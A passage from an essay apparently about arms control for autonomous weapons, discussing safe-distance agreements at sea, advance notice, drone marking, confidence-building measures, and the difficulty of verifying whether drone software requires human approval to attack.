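Governments can also agree on how their uncrewed systems behave. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their warships would keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and avoid mock attacks. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021, along with measures such as marking the systems and keeping them out of certain areas.

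Suppose two navies agree that no uncrewed vessel will come within five kilometres of a crewed warship. The warship's radar can detect a violation without anyone inspecting the vessel's software. A boat with a dead engine could drift across the line, so the agreement would also need a distress signal and a rule against firing on a boat that sends it.

Advance notice works similarly. If a navy announces that 200 drones will exercise in a certain area next Tuesday, a neighbouring country is less likely to mistake them for an attack. Such notice is most useful in peacetime, because a government planning a surprise attack could also announce an exercise.

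Marking is harder to get right. A light or radio signal could show that an aircraft carries no crew, which matters because people are less willing to retaliate for the loss of a drone. But an opponent who detects the signal also learns that it can shoot the aircraft down at little risk. A mark that distinguishes autonomous drones from remotely piloted ones would also be easy to fake.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments may not be ready for arms control on AI and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The United States has proposed one such measure for the CCW, in which states would voluntarily discuss how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. These discussions could reveal differences that a treaty would later have to resolve, but a state that is not applying the law properly can decline to take part.

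### Can anyone check?

Inspecting a nuclear missile is difficult but possible, because the facts inspectors need are physical. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, and the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off.

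An autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may have the same camera, motors, computer and explosive. They may differ only in a few lines of code that determine whether the drone waits for a pilot's command before it attacks. A government would be reluctant to show that code to a rival, who might use it to design a decoy. Even if the rival could read the code, it might not reveal how a trained classifier behaves. Fujimoto and Benz think methods for looking inside neural networks are not yet mature enough to convince all experts.

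Suppose a government allows inspections to check its promise that all 10,000 of its drones need a pilot's approval to attack. Inspectors could calculate a digital fingerprint of the software on each drone they examine and compare it with the fingerprint of an agreed version. If 1% of the drones ran something else, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But the inspectors would learn only what was on the drones that day. If reloading a drone's software takes five minutes, 100 technicians could change all 10,000 in little more than eight hours.

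Inspectors could check other things more reliably. Counting drones and visiting factories would help enforce a ban on mass-produced anti-personnel weapons. Inspectors could also look for a radio receiver, since a drone without one cannot receive an order to abort. The size of the explosive charge would indicate the intended target only roughly, because a charge that can destroy a lorry can also kill people.

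Records can be used to check individual attacks. The tamper-resistant recorders that Altmann and Sauer proposed could also store the software's version and the time of any human approval. They would work best for reusable drones and decision-support software, because the computers survive the attack. The December draft required states to ensure effective ways of investigating and reporting incidents, but only internally, so an outside investigator would still depend on the army's willingness to hand over its records.

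A treaty can work without inspections if breaking it brings little advantage. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies have largely kept to it, but few had much need for such lasers. Autonomous drones that keep working under jamming are far more valuable, so a government would have more reason to cheat and to suspect its rival of cheating. This is a reason to start with rules that others can see being followed, or that an army can follow without giving up much, such as safe distances at sea and a ban on small anti-personnel drones. Limits on how a weapon's software chooses among lawful targets would be much harder to enforce.
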